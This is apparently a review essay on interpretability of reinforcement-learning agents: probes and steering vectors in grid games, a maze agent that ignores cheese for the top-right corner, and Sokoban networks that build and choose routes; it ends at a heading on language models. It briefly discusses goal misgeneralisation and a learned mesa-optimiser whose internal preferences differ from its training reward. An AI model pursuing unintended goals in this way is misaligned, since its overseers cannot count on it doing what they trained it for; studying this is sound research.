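In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a 2026 blog post, two agents share a 9-by-7 grid, and each has to reach a goal at the end of one of three corridors. They are penalized for colliding. Each agent knows its own goal but must infer its partner's from the partner's movements. The post used linear probes on one agent's memory to predict the partner's corridor. The probes' F1 score was 0.344 at the start, about chance level, and 0.903 by the fifth step. At the fourth step, their accuracy was 75.5 per cent.

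The author then added the probe's weights for a corridor to the agent's memory during an episode, scaling them to match the length of the memory vector. The edit changed the action probabilities slightly on that step but didn't change the agent's longer-term behaviour. Only the edit for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random edit, and its effect was 1.35 times as large.

The author thinks the most likely explanation is that the policy depends on directions other than the one the probe found. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The partner remains visible, so the next observation could have restored the correct information. Adding evidence for one corridor also doesn't remove the evidence for another. Finally, the edit was as large as the memory vector itself, so it may have pushed the network well outside its normal range.

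It is also unclear how much the agent had inferred. By the fifth step, the partner's position may reveal its corridor, and the post gives no score for a probe on the raw observation. Both agents used the same network. The author calls this a massive confound, because what looks like knowledge of the partner may come from the shared weights.

A value probe could fail in the same way, since value is also several steps removed from any one action. A large effect might not help either. When the author tried to repeat the edit in the cooking game Overcooked, injecting the probe's weights for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the author couldn't tell what the edit had made the agent perceive. By contrast, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* could predict specific moves in Sokoban because its probes were tied to individual squares.

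### Finding a direction that changes the choice

In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained agents to reach a goal in a small grid by either an upper or a lower route. They then edited activations to try to make the agents prefer one route. Contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, adds the difference between the average activations in two sets of examples, here trips by each route. K-Steer trains a nonlinear classifier to tell the sets apart and shifts activations along its gradient. COAST transforms the activations to favour patterns found in one set but not the other.

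| Method | Upper route, when steering towards it | Lower route, when steering towards it |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43% | 57% |
| Random direction | 45% | 57% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 41% | 52% |
| K-Steer | 45% | 56% |
| COAST | 49% | 51% |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 86% | 92% |

The contrast-based methods fail because activations at the fork are the same whichever route the agent then takes. These agents have no memory, so their activations h depend only on the current observation, and the contrast at the fork is h − h = 0. The activations differ only once the agent is on one route or the other. The resulting direction therefore describes where the agent is, and adding it at the fork doesn't make either action more likely.

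Policy Gradient Steering instead asks how the activations would have to change to make the better-rewarded actions more probable. For an agent's own play, its steering vector is

v = average of (G − baseline)·∇_h log π(a | o)

where o is the observation, G is the return under a new reward that favours the desired route, and ∇_h log π(a | o) is the direction in activation space that most increases the log-probability of the chosen action. At the fork, this gradient differs between the two actions even though h is the same.

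To set the strength of the edit, Poupart and colleagues use

α = √(2ε / (vᵀFv))

where F measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to small edits, and ε is the desired Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. This makes comparisons with random edits fairer. In a simulated football game, a random edit calibrated to the same target left one team with 5.6 completed passes per match, compared to 6.0 without any edit. Policy Gradient Steering raised the number to 29.8, although results varied widely between matches.

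A value probe has the same problem as the contrast-based methods. It learns to distinguish promising states from unpromising ones, but an agent choosing an action is in a single state with a single V. For one team, the football critic's typical estimates rose steadily from the central defenders to the forwards, so much of the variation in value reflected which player was active rather than the choice that player faced. Subtracting the activations in low-value states from those in high-value states could easily produce a direction for "forward" that doesn't help a player choose between passing and shooting.

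The success of Policy Gradient Steering is not evidence that the agents represent value, because the method would find a direction even in an agent that maps observations straight to actions. Poupart and colleagues also caution that changing behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. But the method could help interpret a null result. Suppose that, at some layer, it reverses an agent's choice, while an edit of the same length along the direction decoded for the difference in action values has no effect. Since the layer can influence the choice, either the decoded direction is wrong or the agent doesn't use it.

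## What do maze-solving agents represent about their goal?

An agent that searches mazes for a piece of cheese is easier to study than one that plays Pong, because its goal is a visible object. Researchers can move the cheese and check whether the agent's activations and behaviour change accordingly.

Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for their research on goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations that differ from its training. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Each layer applies the same small filters across the picture and produces grids of activations, called channels, that keep the picture's layout. The network has no memory and receives a 64 × 64 picture of the whole maze at every step. The agent then moves one square in one of four directions or stays put. Reaching the cheese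 earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

The agent always starts in the bottom-left corner. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, and the agent learned to reach it in almost every episode. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) investigates what determines this choice and how the network represents the cheese.

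### Predicting which way the agent will go

The mazes have no loops, so only one shortest path connects any two squares. The decision square is where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and excluded those that had no decision square or had the cheese in the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the remaining 5,239 mazes, which is the accuracy of always predicting that it will.

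To do better, they used logistic regression:

P(agent reaches the cheese) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁·d₁ + w₂·d₂ + w₃·d₃)))

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are three distances in the maze, and fitting determines b and the weights. With all three distances, the predictions were 82.4 per cent accurate on held-out mazes.

| Distance | Weight | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
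| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The weights are negative, so the agent is less likely to reach cheese that is farther away by any of these measures. The prediction scores 0.38 on a scale where always guessing "cheese" scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

An agent that compared accurate estimates of return would always go to the cheese, because the corner is empty. This agent sometimes doesn't, so it evidently isn't comparing accurate estimates. It might still compare inaccurate ones, since it never saw cheese outside the top-right region during training and couldn't learn what return such cheese gives. That would also explain why the distance from the cheese to the corner is the best predictor of whether the agent goes to the cheese.

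The role of straight-line distance from the decision square is harder to reconcile with value. Discounting depends on the number of steps, so two pieces of cheese ten steps away are worth the same even if one is much closer in a straight line. Mini and colleagues suspect that visual closeness affects the agent's choice anyway. However, step distance and straight-line distance from the decision square are strongly correlated (0.886), which makes their effects hard to separate. The researchers also fitted the regression to 12 related networks trained with other cheese regions. The weight for straight-line distance was zero in three of them and positive in a fourth.

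The evidence for path length is stronger. Mini and colleagues compared two mazes that had both straight-line distances the same but a longer path to the cheese in one. The agent was far less likely to take that longer path. An agent that estimated discounted return would behave this way, but so would one with a simpler tendency to pursue cheese only when the path to it is short.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

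A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations (32,768 in total). Mini and colleagues looked through the channels by eye and found 11 that track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive around the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moves when the cheese does.

To test whether the agent uses these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from other mazes. If the channels affect behaviour only by indicating where the cheese is, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behaviour, even if the walls are different. Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were in that other location.

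Across 200 mazes, swapping in activations from a maze with a different cheese location changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the location matched. Even if the hypothesis were exactly right, the 40 per cent figure wouldn't reach 100, because the same move can be right for two cheese locations and because the agent ignores some cheese. When Mini and colleagues swapped in activations from mazes with the cheese far from the top-right corner, the agent often walked to the corner, as it does when real cheese is far away. But the 11 per cent figure should have been close to zero, so the channels probably carry other information that affects the choice.

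A broader measure, the change in action probabilities averaged over all the free squares in 30 mazes, gave weaker support. For the 11 channels, the change was 0.88 per cent when the cheese location matched and 1.26 per cent when the source maze was chosen at random. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. Only the cheese-tracking channels responded to where the cheese was, but the difference was small, and Mini and colleagues say the results seem somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicts. This may be partly because the average includes long corridors where the location of the cheese makes little difference to the next move.

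### Moving the target by hand

If the agent reads the cheese's location from these channels, writing in a false location should redirect the agent. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited activation.

To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the normalised path probability:

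P_path = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

The actions are those on the shortest path from the start to the target, and t is the number of steps. Taking the t-th root makes short and long paths comparable. If the agent takes each correct step with probability 0.9, the result is 0.9 for a path of any length.

In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. This difference compounds over a path. On a ten-step path, an agent with a constant probability of 0.647 per step would walk straight to the target 1.3 per cent of the time, and one with 0.695 would do so 2.6 per cent of the time. These figures exclude walks in which the agent took a wrong step and corrected it.

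The single edit used +5.5 in channel 55, about nine times the channel's usual value of around 0.6 where the cheese is, so it might trigger responses that never occur in ordinary play. The edit to all 11 channels used only +1.0 in each and worked better, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on one extreme value. The swaps between mazes are also reassuring because they use activations that the network produced.

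Neither edit gave full control. The agent was harder to redirect to squares far from its usual route to the top-right corner. One of the researchers, commenting under the team's first blog post on the work, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, guessed that editing about 11 activations would succeed half the time for the top-left corner and 14 per cent of the time for the bottom-right, but had not measured it. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has ways to register the cheese besides the 11 channels.

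### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also built two steering vectors at the same layer. The cheese vector is the difference that the cheese makes to the activations when the agent is at the start:

v = h(maze with cheese, agent at start) − h(same maze without cheese, agent at start)

They then subtracted v from the layer's activations at every step of the agent's walk. On the starting square, the result is guaranteed because subtracting v gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. The experiment therefore tests whether v also works once the agent has moved.

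Across 100 mazes, the intervention lowered the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of a similar size instead made the agent's movements incoherent, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the effect.

Two results suggest that subtracting v hides the cheese at one location rather than weakening the agent's general attraction to cheese. First, adding v had almost no effect, though it should have made the agent seek cheese more if v measured that attraction. Cheese that is already plainly visible can't be made much more visible. Second, the vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze, as expected if subtracting v hides only that spot.

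In several mazes, the agent behaved the same whether the researchers subtracted the vector or removed the cheese from the picture. In at least one maze it didn't, so this explanation is incomplete.

A reader of the blog post suggested extending the test by trying the subtraction at different layers. Subtracting the cheese from the pixels would erase it, and subtracting the corresponding vector from a later layer should also work as long as the network is still mostly decoding the picture. The layer at which the method stops working might show where the network begins to choose a move.

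To compute the top-right vector, the researchers edited a maze so that a path reached its top-right corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to head for that corner. In one maze where it normally stopped short, it reached the corner. However, subtracting the vector didn't make the agent less likely to go there.

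Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that adding the vector raises this priority. If so, subtracting the vector should lower it. It is easier to explain why subtraction fails if the vector signals an open path in the corner, by analogy with the cheese vector. Most mazes have no such path, so there would be no path for the subtraction to hide.

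The two vectors can be combined. When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

### Why location is not value

A commenter on the blog post asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that "motivation" was shorthand for the parts of the network that draw the agent to a place that depends on where the cheese is. By this definition, information about the cheese's location counts as part of the motivation. But a part of the network can guide the agent to the cheese without containing an estimate of the value of reaching it.

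As in the corridor, the agent can't work out which way to go from the value alone. The location of the cheese doesn't determine the value either. Suppose the cheese is on the same square in two mazes, but the walls make the path to it 5 steps long in one and 15 in the other. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the value is 6.56 in the first maze and 2.29 in the second.

The swaps between mazes with matching cheese locations partly test whether the 11 channels carry the cheese's location or the state value. Those mazes had different walls, so the path to the cheese, and therefore the value, would often have differed. If the channels carried the value and the agent acted on it, the swaps would often have given it the wrong value. The most likely action changed in only 11 per cent of cases, which fits location better. This isn't conclusive, because a wrong value might not change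 the action even in an agent that computes state value.

The network's structure is further evidence for this. Each convolution passes information only a short distance across the picture, so halfway through the network, cheese in the middle of the picture can affect only about 100 of the 256 activations in a channel. These channels can detect a nearby yellow object, but they can't yet have traced a long path through a large maze. If the network estimates the return from reaching distant cheese, it must do so mostly in later layers.

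The cheese vector worked only when the cheese was near its original location, even though the vector would include any change in estimated value that the cheese caused at that layer. A direction that represented expected return in general should have had a similar effect wherever the cheese was.

The network represents where the cheese is, and the agent uses that information, but the same channels also track cheese that the agent then walks away from. Mini and colleagues did not isolate an estimate of expected return in the part of the network that chooses actions. The critic's estimate is available in the last layer before the output heads because the two heads share a trunk, but that doesn't show whether the actor's head uses it.

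### What readers predicted, and what the team measured

Before publishing their results, the researchers invited readers to predict them. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project and writes online as TurnTrout, listed the questions in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* and asked for a probability for each. The table gives the range of answers readers posted, but only a handful replied, and one had already discussed the results with the team.

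| Forecast | Readers' probabilities | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe halfway through the network recovers the cheese's coordinates with over 70% accuracy | 60–80% | No result in the paper |
| The team concludes that the policy combines at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner | 60–85% | It concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending on the maze |
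| The network has a single objective that it plans over | 0.5–80% | The team's conclusion counts against this |
| Editing at most 0.01% of activations sends the agent to a range of places in at least 75% of mazes | 1–40% | One activation (0.003%) redirects it to some places, but the paper gives no share of mazes |
| An edit cuts cheese-reaching by 90% without greatly reducing visits to the corner | 50–70% | The median probability of stepping towards the cheese fell by 96% at the decision square |
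| At decision squares, the actor's likeliest action is the one the critic rates highest at least 75% of the time | 20–85% | No result in the paper |

Readers disagreed most about the table's forecast on a single objective. In the comments on the blog post, one of the researchers pointed out that "go to the top-right region" could not be all the agent had learned, because the region had 25 squares and the agent still had to find the cheese once it got there. The researcher took this as support for shard theory, which holds that training produces several separate influences on behaviour, each active in different situations. The maze results fit that description, but they don't rule out a single flawed estimate of return that is high near the corner and near visible cheese.

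It is unclear whether anyone on the team ever ran the coordinate probe. TurnTrout had promised to post the answers in a retrospective, but *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023) lists only four posts in the series, on the forecasts, the main results, the top-right vector and the behavioural statistics. In a comment on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team says that they don't have answers to all the questions, and that they included some to avoid giving away what they had found.

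The probe would probably have succeeded. Suppose one channel is 1 in the cell that contains the cheese and 0 everywhere else. A linear probe can read the cheese's column by weighting each cell by its column number, and its row by using row numbers instead. The real channels are messier and coarser, with 16 × 16 cells for a 25 × 25 maze, but the probe could combine 11 of them. Success would have shown little, though, because the cheese is a distinctive yellow square in the picture and a probe on the raw pixels might have located it too. The swaps and edits are much better evidence that the agent uses the location.

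Later probes of the same network were used to predict whether the cheese was present and its straight-line distance from the agent. The data came from an empty 15 × 15 maze with the agent and the cheese in every possible combination of positions. Probes detected the cheese almost perfectly at most layers and with 90 per cent accuracy at the policy head. At the layer with the 11 channels, a probe using 10,000 activations predicted the distance with an R-squared of 0.98.

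In the empty maze, however, adding cheese changed the agent's movements only when the cheese was nearby. The cheese's effect on the later layers had also faded considerably by the time the agent was about four squares away along the diagonal. The distance was therefore decodable even from positions where the cheese barely influenced the next move.

These distance scores are the closest the maze research comes to a value probe. In an empty maze where the cheese always earns 10, a value probe could score well by using distance alone, as in the corridor. The layer that responded most to nearby cheese also feeds both output heads, so the critic's training may have made that layer sensitive to distance.

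The last forecast in the table concerns value more directly. Testing it involves comparing the critic's estimates for the neighbouring squares at a fork and checking whether the actor prefers the square with the higher estimate. The team worked on this comparison but did not include it in the paper. Frequent disagreement would have been evidence that the actor doesn't follow the critic's estimates, but agreement would have been harder to interpret because both could favour the corner for separate reasons.

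### An agent with several targets

The maze agent had only one object to find, so it could devote particular channels to that object. Later researchers used another Procgen game, Heist, to study an agent that has to pursue several targets in order. The Heist agent collects up to three keys, first blue, then green, then red, to open the locks between it and a gem. The researchers used PPO to train a smaller network, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15.

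They found no separate set of channels for each target in the later convolutional layers. They put each of the three keys and the gem in turn at the end of the same T-shaped maze and recorded the average activation of each channel as the agent walked. The same channels responded to all four objects, and their activations followed nearly the same course over time, with average correlations of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth. The overall level of activation differed between objects.

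This suggested a crude edit, adding the same number to every activation in a layer. The researchers tried it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different object in each arm. Without an edit, the agent took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 throughout the fourth layer made it take the green key 94 per cent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key 52 per cent of the time. The agent could still find its way around the maze. The right offset was hard to predict, and the researchers aren't sure why subtracting favours the red key.

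Their explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around it rise to nearly zero. Adding a positive number everywhere would then imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone.

To test this, the researchers set the activations in three of the four arms to zero, a value within their normal range. The agent went to the remaining arm every time. When they shuffled the objects between the arms, it still avoided the arms with zeroed activations. The edited activations therefore influence where the agent goes but don't specify which object is there. Most of these results come from one saved version of one small network, and the researchers consider repeating them in other games and architectures the most important next step.

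In Heist, the average activation of a channel in the fourth layer rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over one episode as the agent collected the keys. The expected return also rises over an episode, because the gem gets closer. A value probe trained on that channel could therefore score well, even though the edits suggest that the channel marks where the agent still has to go rather than estimating value.

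## Do Sokoban agents act on value or on a plan?

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. Sokoban therefore requires more foresight than the maze, where the agent could head for a visible piece of cheese. An agent that plays Sokoban well might compare the expected returns of different moves, or it might store a route through the grid and follow it.

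Two teams examined the internals of the same kind of network to find out whether Sokoban agents act on value or on a plan. FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, published *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and a team led from the University of Cambridge published *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both papers.

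### The puzzle and the agent

FAR.AI's levels are 10 × 10 grids with a wall around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent gets a reward of −0.1 for every move, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and +10 for finishing the level. The discount factor is 0.97.

The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its three layers keep the layout of the grid, and it runs through them three times before each move. Its activations carry over from one move to the next, which gives it memory. Each layer has 32 channels and stores two numbers per channel for every square, so a probe on one square of one layer takes 64 numbers as input.

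The FAR.AI team trained the network for two billion steps with IMPALA, an actor-critic method. The actor and critic share the three recurrent layers and a further layer of 256 units, and separate only at their final linear outputs. The critic's training therefore helped shape the recurrent layers that the team probed.

The trained agent solves 99.3 per cent of ordinary test levels, 76.6 per cent of medium ones and 42.8 per cent of hard ones. If it first sees the opening position for six steps without being able to move, its success rate on medium levels rises to 81.3 per cent. In the levels it solves only with those extra steps, it tends to push the first box too early when it doesn't get them.

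### What the value probe recovered

FAR.AI trained value probes to predict the critic's output on hard levels, excluding the first five steps of each episode. The table gives the range of scores across layers.

| Input to the probe | Numbers per layer | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Every square of the grid | 6,400 | 97.7–99.7% |
| Each channel averaged over the grid | 64 | 95.2–99.5% |
| A single square | 64 | 41.0–79.2% |

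The probe did almost as well on averaged channels, even though averaging discards the location of everything in a channel. The team thinks the first two kinds of probe are probably counting the squares the agent will step on, and the number of squares almost fully determines the value.

Suppose a channel is 1 on every square the agent will visit and 0 elsewhere. If the route covers 24 of the 100 squares, the channel's average is 0.24, and the probe can multiply that by 100 to get the count. The channel's value at a single square shows whether the agent will visit that square, but not how long the route is. A probe on a single square may still score fairly well because the network feeds averages and maximums of its channels back to every square at the next step.

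The reward scheme makes the count very informative. If one box is left and the agent will finish in n moves, the value is

V(n) = 11·γⁿ⁻¹ − 0.1·(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹)

When γ is 0.97, the value is 10.9 with one move left, 7.49 with ten and 2.55 with thirty. If the number of moves left, n, is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 30, a straight line in n accounts for 98.6 per cent of the variation in value. As in the corridor, a readout of the remaining distance would look almost exactly like a readout of value.

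Levels that the agent has made unsolvable could separate return from the number of different squares the agent will step on. The FAR.AI team reports that the agent walks in cycles in these levels until time runs out. It will step on few different squares, as it does when it has nearly finished a level, but its return will be negative. The agent fails most hard levels, so the probes' data probably included many such states. If so, the probes' high scores suggest that they picked up something besides the number of squares, such as whether the planned routes connect the boxes to targets.

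In any case, a high score is unsurprising, because the critic computes the label from the last of these layers.

### Accurate probes that hardly change behaviour

The FAR.AI team also trained probes to predict what the agent would do. For each square, the box-direction probe predicts which way a box will next move from it, if at all, and the agent-direction probe does the same for the agent. Two other probes predict which box the agent will move next and which target it will fill next. The box-direction probe was the most accurate and could predict over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance.

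To measure each probe's causal effect, the researchers edited the activations to change the probe's output and checked whether the agent's behavior changed to match. They used the smallest edit that raised the score of the chosen output to a set level. For the direction probes, they also set the scores of the other directions to zero. They tried several strengths and kept the best, because weak edits did nothing and strong ones made the agent act at random.

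| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average effect is the share of all edits that worked. For the best-case measure, the team tried all three alternatives to the agent's original choice and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious deadlock. They introduced this measure because the agent seemed to resist edits that would have left a box permanently stuck.

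Three tries give more chances to succeed than one. If the tries were independent and each succeeded at the average rate, the best-case figures would be 87.0, 19.8, 15.6 and 13.2 per cent, close to those in the table. The best-case column is therefore weak evidence that deadlocks lowered the average. The averages are a better guide to how often an edit has the effect its content predicts.

The next-box probe is slightly more accurate than the agent-direction probe, but editing along its direction had the intended effect only 5.5 per cent of the time, so accuracy is a poor guide to causal effect. This may be because the network doesn't store the next box as a separate fact. If its layers contain a route for every box, a probe can decode which box comes first from those routes, but an edit along the probe's direction won't change them.

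The value probe may be reading out a total that the actor doesn't use, since a linear readout can itself sum along a route. The causal tests didn't include the value probe.

The low figures don't prove that the network ignores this information. The researchers edited only the square that currently held the box, target or agent, while other squares still held the old plan. They suggest that this contradiction may have caused some of the failures. When they stopped editing, the agent also usually found a better plan and followed it instead.

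### Steering the agent onto a longer route

The Cambridge-led team trained its own DRC agent for 250 million steps and probed it for two concepts: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square, with "never" as a possible answer for each. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports that probes on the agent's activations did far better than probes on the raw board. Giving the probes the neighbouring squares as well hardly improved them, so the agent seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

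For the causal test, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent had to either walk to the part of the board with the boxes or push a box to a target. By default, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to the square where that route began. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

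They tested 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. For comparison, they made the same edits with random directions of similar length.

| Layer edited | Walking route: probe | Walking route: random | Box route: probe | Box route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

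The results for the third layer are the most convincing, especially for boxes. In the first layer, random edits redirected the box more than half as often as the probe's edits did. For walking, the results of random edits had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets of random directions, so some of these levels may have been easy to disrupt.

These edits changed the agent's behaviour over a whole episode, and plans decoded from the edited runs showed the new route. After the edits changed its plan, the agent took the long route even though each extra move reduces the return by 0.1, which is good evidence that it acts on the plan. But the experiment doesn't show why the agent preferred the short route before the edits. The agent could have compared returns or followed a simpler rule for building routes.

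### Why the teams disagreed about the agent's own direction

Editing the agent's direction worked over 90 per cent of the time in one study and 7.1 per cent of the time in the other. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. The Cambridge-led team edited several squares at once, repeated the edits at every step, and used simple levels in which the agent could choose how to walk to the boxes. FAR.AI edited one square at a time in difficult levels, where the agent's path often depends on which box it is pushing.

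FAR.AI's small experiments fit this explanation. In a level with one box and two equally good paths, editing the agent's direction did determine which path it took. In an almost empty level with more possible routes, editing the box's direction worked better. The team concluded that the agent prioritizes its plan for the boxes and uses its plan for its own movement as a secondary guide.

### Does the agent compare the values of plans?

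Both teams found that the network stores a plan and acts on it, but they disagreed about how it forms the plan. The Cambridge-led team concluded that the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and adapts them. The team saw the decoded routes change while the network was still processing a position. In one example, the agent first planned to push a box along an obvious but impossible route, then switched to a longer one that worked. In another, it changed the target it had planned for a box. The routes seemed to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, as in bidirectional search.

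The same team also gave the agent five steps to think in each of 1,000 episodes. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those steps, which suggests that the plan was improving. During training, the agent began to benefit from thinking time around the time its plans became easy to decode.

This is good evidence that the agent revises its plans, but weaker evidence that it evaluates them. A route could disappear because the network has estimated a low return for it, or because a local rule deletes routes that run into walls.

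FAR.AI used a stricter definition of search, which requires an agent to generate several plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and choose the plan with the highest value. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, it concluded with low confidence that the agent doesn't do this. The researchers inspected the outputs of their single-square value probe and found no sign that it gave the values of different plans. They also found little relation between how much thinking time a level needed and how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

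The team had good reason for its low confidence. It notes that the agent could be searching with a different heuristic than A* uses, and that the rest of its evidence fits either view. The value probe was also poorly suited to finding competing plans. It was trained to predict the critic's estimate for the current position, which is the same number for every square, so its training did not reward distinguishing a good route from a bad one. A better label would be the return from forcing the agent to carry out each plan.

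### Channels that build and compare routes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the FAR.AI network in much more detail in *Interpreting learned search*, inspecting all 96 of its channels and labelling 75. They called 59 of the labelled channels "path channels" because they mark the planned routes of the agent and the boxes. For example, a box-down channel is active on the squares from which the agent plans to push a box down.

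Routes develop in a few steps:

1. The network marks short segments next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Its weights extend each segment by one square at a time, straight ahead if possible and with a turn if not.
3. Walls and targets add negative activation, which stops the route from growing through them.
4. If a route reaches a dead end, the negative activation spreads back along it and weakens it, so that another branch can take over.
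5. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested parts of this account by changing the network. When they cut the connections between the box-down and box-right channels, two competing routes stayed active instead of one. In another level, they made the negative activation near a wall positive. The network then kept its route and planned to push the box through the wall. When they repeated this second test on cases from 512 levels, the change prevented the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases for channels representing distant moves and 48.9 per cent for channels representing imminent moves.

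Editing the channels by their labels also worked better than editing with FAR.AI's earlier probes. Edits to the box channels produced an alternative action in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for the box-direction probe. Edits to the agent channels did so in 53.2 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent for the agent-direction probe. The agent-direction probe's low score was therefore partly due to the probe and the edit, and doesn't prove that agent-direction information hardly mattered.

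The action comes from another set of channels that pick out the next move from the planned route and copy it across the grid. Editing this copy changed the action 99.7 per cent of the time. The actor's final layers can read the next move from these channels without any information about how much return it will bring.

These findings move FAR.AI's earlier position closer to the Cambridge-led team's. The network holds competing routes at the same time and has a mechanism for choosing between them. Whether this counts as comparing values depends on what the activations measure.

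### A preference that ignores the cost of moving

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the path activations as analogous to a value function. The activations carry positive and negative signals along a route, and their strength determines which route survives. They resemble action values in that they rank the directions available from each square.

However, they don't track expected return. The researchers tested this on a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They started the network with both routes in its memory, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares to complete on the longer route and two on the shorter one, it chose the shorter route.

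An accurate estimate of return would be higher for the shorter route either way. If each square took one move and the push onto the target finished the level, the formula for V(n) would give about 8.5 for the short route and 6.5 for the long one. The network instead favoured whichever route reached the target first with strong activation. In normal play that is usually the shorter one, because routes grow one square at a time. The agent can therefore behave as if it were minimising the penalty for its moves, even though the path channels don't represent that penalty.

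The activations fade as routes get longer. This seems to be a limitation of the network rather than discounting, since it left the network unable to finish its plans on grids much larger than those it had trained on. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve a type of zigzag level on grids of up to 25 × 25, compared with 15 × 15 before.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that itself pursues a goal through internal search. They also say its value function differs from its training reward. There is strong evidence that the network has an internal process that builds and selects routes. Calling that process's scores a value function is more debatable, because they ignore the penalty the agent receives on every move. The path activations are better described as preferences between moves.

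### Is there a separate value signal?

Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably estimates return by counting the active squares in the path channels, which matches FAR.AI's earlier explanation of the value probe. They don't trace the critic's calculation through the weights, but if they are right, the network derives its value estimate from the plan, and the actor can follow the same plan without using the estimate.

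The nearest thing to a value unit is one square of a channel in the last recurrent layer, which they describe as unclear in their informal notes. Its activation is constant and negative for the first half of an episode, then rises steadily. They suggest, with a question mark, that it tracks "value or timesteps". Either would produce this pattern in a successful episode. Another channel becomes steadily more active along the outer walls during an episode, which they interpret as tracking time.

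A value estimate could also be hidden in the 21 channels that the researchers couldn't label. They are confident that these channels affect the action only through the path channels, but an estimate of return could still influence which route the network builds. They also don't know how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the agent by one square can change its plan for no obvious reason.

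Four more networks trained from different random starting points developed similar path channels and weights for extending routes, so the planning mechanism isn't peculiar to one training run. There is no similar evidence for the possible value unit. A first test would be to hold that square's activation fixed throughout an episode. If the critic's output changed but the agent's moves did not, the square would contribute to the critic's estimate but not to the agent's decisions.

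## Do language models acting as policies use the value that can be read from them?

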